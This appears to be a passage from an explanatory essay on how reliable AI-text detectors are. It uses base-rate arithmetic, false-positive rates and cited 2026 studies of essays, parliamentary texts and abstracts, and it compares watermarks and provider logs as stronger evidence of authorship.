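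The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate).

Here the odds before the verdict are 20 to 980, or about 0.02. A "Claude" verdict multiplies them by 98, which gives odds of 2 to 1. The table shows how often that verdict is right for other shares of Claude texts and other error rates, with recall still at 98%.

| False-positive rate | Claude wrote 20% | Claude wrote 2% | Claude wrote 0.3% |
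|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 67% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 99.5% | 97% |

The relevant share is the one among the texts that someone checks. The first column may apply to a teacher who runs the detector only on essays that already look suspicious, and the last to a teacher who runs it on every essay.

*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024. Pangram flagged 105 of them, or 0.3%, as containing some machine-written content. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 325 false alarms, so the rate on these reports must have been much lower, but we can't tell from the count how much lower. At a rate of 0.3%, nearly all of the 105 would be false alarms, and at 0.01% only about three would be.

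A detector's false-positive rate for Claude also depends on where the other texts came from. If 20 of the other 980 came from Kimi K3, whose writing the best chatbots nearly always mistake for Claude's, only about two in five "Claude" verdicts would be right.

### False accusations of human writers

An overall false-positive rate doesn't show whose texts are misattributed. Suppose that, of 1,000 texts, people wrote 900, Claude wrote 20 and other models wrote 80. One detector wrongly attributes 1% of the human texts and 1% of the other models' texts to Claude. Another wrongly attributes 0.01% of the human texts and 12% of the other models' texts. Both have a false-positive rate of about 1%, but the first flags nine human texts per 1,000 texts checked, while the second flags about one per 11,000.

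"A machine wrote this" and "the machine was Claude" are best treated as separate claims. If a calibrated system gives a text probabilities of 0.01 for human, 0.60 for Claude and 0.39 for GPT, the first claim is 99% likely and the second only 60%.

The best detectors now rarely mistake human text for machine text on standard test collections. Desai and colleagues checked 9,687 English documents they could trust to be human-written, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none while Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Pangram's true error rate may still be above zero, since a detector that wrongly flags 0.03% of human documents would flag none in a sample this size about one time in twenty. The sample also excludes non-English text and messy web pages, such as old articles with a machine-written summary added at the end.

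Desai and colleagues then ran the detectors on 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from November 2026. Pangram labelled 812 of them human, and the other detectors' labels differed from Pangram's more often than the earlier results would suggest.

| Detector | Flagged, 9,687 human documents | Flagged, 812 recent articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% |
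| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% |

Nobody knows who wrote the recent articles. Desai and colleagues warn that some may come from newer models with unfamiliar styles, in which case Pangram missed them and the other detectors were right. Carbon's 0.5% is only four articles. The comparison also can't show how often Pangram wrongly labels human writing as AI, because it takes Pangram's "human" labels as correct.

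Detectors differ so much that one detector's false-alarm rate is no guide to another's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when almost no web text should have been machine-written. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, and an open detector flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. At the open detector's rate, if machines wrote 2% of the texts, about four in five flagged texts would be human-written. The two detectors had no false alarms in common, so a rule requiring both to agree would have flagged none of the control pages. Agreement was less reliable among the three Copyleaks classifiers, which sometimes made the same mistake.

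A person is more likely to be wrongly flagged when more of their texts are checked. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT was available, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% and Pangram for 0.3%. If errors fell at random, GPTZero's rate per essay would be about 0.16%. These figures count only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" labels and Pangram's "AI" labels. When they also counted "mixed" labels and GPTZero's lower-confidence labels, GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold. They found no sign that international applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, although earlier research on detectors had reported such a difference.

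A small change in what someone submits can also change the verdict. When Isley and colleagues stripped headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files, 1,015 essays got a different label, 865 of them changing from "AI" to something else. A teacher who uploads the whole file, including the assignment question, could therefore get a false alarm unrelated to the student's writing.

### Refusing to judge short texts

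Short texts contain less evidence, so a detector needs a way to decline to classify them. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built one into a detector that classifies written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one as human or machine. The detector is linear. It adds up weights for single words and word pairs, and labels a text "machine" if the total is above zero.

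Suvanto and colleagues turned the sum into a confidence by grouping held-out paragraphs by the size of the sum, ignoring its sign, and measuring the detector's accuracy in each group. They set the cut-off at the lowest group with at least 98% accuracy, which was 5 for English and 7 for Swedish. The detector doesn't label paragraphs whose sum is closer to zero than the cut-off or that have fewer than 30 words. It flags a text if it labels any paragraph "machine". These rules left 3.7% of the British texts and 2.1% of the Swedish ones without a verdict.

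| False-positive rate | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Single paragraphs, no cut-off | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Whole texts, any paragraph flagged, with cut-off | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Whole texts judged as one unit | 0.13% | 0.03% |

The last two rows come from texts that predate ChatGPT. Judging each text as a whole produced far fewer false positives, only one per country, but it can miss a single machine-written paragraph in a long statement. Raising the cut-off to 10 also brought the paragraph method's false-positive rate close to zero, but the detector then gave a verdict on only 82% of the British texts and 94% of the Swedish ones. A cut-off chosen from these results may do a little worse on new texts, because Suvanto and colleagues report the low rate for the same old texts that guided the choice.

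Their results also show the effect of rare sources in real data. The paragraph method flagged 4.4% of British texts in 2023 and 15.5% in 2026. If its false-positive rate stayed at 2.4%, about half of the 2023 flags were false but only about 15% of the 2026 ones. A flag from the same detector became more trustworthy because more politicians were using chatbots. But the false-positive rate may have risen, since the method flagged 3.5% of texts in 2022, nearly all of them written before ChatGPT came out. That rise could be chance, as there were only about 770 texts a year, but if 3.5% is the right figure, about four-fifths of the 2023 flags were false.

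### Texts with two authors

All these calculations assume that each text has one true source. If a student writes a draft and Claude polishes it, "human" and "Claude" are each partly right. If GPT then shortens the result, "GPT" is partly right too. Huang and colleagues treat co-written text as a separate problem from naming one source, and allow "both" as a label. They note that even when all the authors are human, blending styles hides what each person contributed.

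Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, show how much a verdict depends on the label. They had Gemini 3 Flash revise 642 published abstracts and write new ones from the same articles. The table gives the share of abstracts each detector flagged.

| Abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
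| Revised by Gemini, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Revised by Gemini, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97% | 85% |

Pangram flagged 64.4% of the revised abstracts as machine-written. That means it missed 35.6% of them if a revised abstract counts as machine-written, or had a false-positive rate of 64.4% if it counts as the scientist's own work. Because the error rate depends on how such texts are labelled, Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on human texts that a model had rewritten.

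The title of Karr and colleagues' paper claims more than these figures support. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals written before chatbots, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. The problem is a policy that treats every flag as cheating when the rules allow help with wording. The revisions also went beyond grammar checks, since the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human.

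The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of the theology ones. Theologians' writing style alone probably doesn't explain the higher rate, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15. Some of the recent authors probably used a chatbot, but nobody has checked.

Desai and colleagues split the verdict in two by having chatbots judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas. When a model had written up or polished a person's work, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as a machine's 81% of the time and the ideas as a person's 99% of the time. For a school that cares about the student's thinking, the verdict on the ideas is more useful than the name of a model.

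Some detectors report what share of a text is machine-written, which readers can easily mistake for a probability. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a French journal article from 2024 that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 rated the article 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages fell in segments that it labelled human with high confidence. In other trials, the same sentences received different labels when the text around them changed. These few hand-picked cases are weak evidence about error rates, but they are a reason not to treat the label on a sentence as a finding about that sentence.

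### Resemblance is not proof

A "Claude" verdict means that the text's style matches Claude's more closely than that of any other source the detector covers. The text could still come from a person who writes that way, a model trained on Claude's output, or a human draft that Claude edited. A "human" verdict is also limited, because rewording can greatly weaken the signal. Karr and colleagues point out that someone who openly uses a model for light editing may be more likely to be punished than someone who tries to hide its use.

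A chatbot's reasons for its verdict don't make resemblance proof of authorship either. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before the era of language models. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, and Opus 5.5's verdict on the prose changed for only four. Four verdicts, about 2%, also changed when they reran the same prompt on the unaltered texts. The dates Opus 5.5 cited had evidently not determined its verdicts.

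In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* asked only a few months too early, given how well chatbots now do on this task. But the accusation of misconduct failed, and even a detector with an excellent average record could not have settled whether this writer had used a model.

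A watermark would be stronger evidence. Suvanto and colleagues explain that a model can carry one if it favours certain tokens as it writes. Suppose a secret key marks half of the vocabulary at each position, and the model picks marked tokens more often than chance. In 200 tokens from any other source, about 100 should be marked, give or take 7, and a count of 140 would arise by chance less than once in ten million texts. This error rate follows from the watermark's design, so nobody has to estimate it from a sample of human essays, and it should be the same for theologians and chemists. A match also points to a particular developer's system rather than just a similar style. However, a match doesn't show whether the model wrote the whole essay or only polished a draft, and the absence of a watermark proves little, because the model may not have had one or someone may have reworded the text.

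If the provider keeps logs, they could show more. A logged reply that matches an essay word for word would identify the model version, the account and the time. The logged request would also show whether the user asked for a whole essay or pasted in their own draft for correction. But only the provider can search its logs, privacy rules may prevent it from sharing them, and a model that runs on someone's own computer leaves no such record.

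Teachers seldom have either kind of evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend that they look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed use of AI and the student's own account of the work, and never rely on a detector's score alone. In the first example, a "Claude" verdict left odds of 2 to 1 that Claude wrote the essay. Suppose the revision history shows hours of gradual writing and rewriting, and such a history is ten times as common when students write their own essays as when Claude writes them. The odds formula then gives odds of 2 to 10, and the chance that Claude wrote the essay drops from 67% to 17%.
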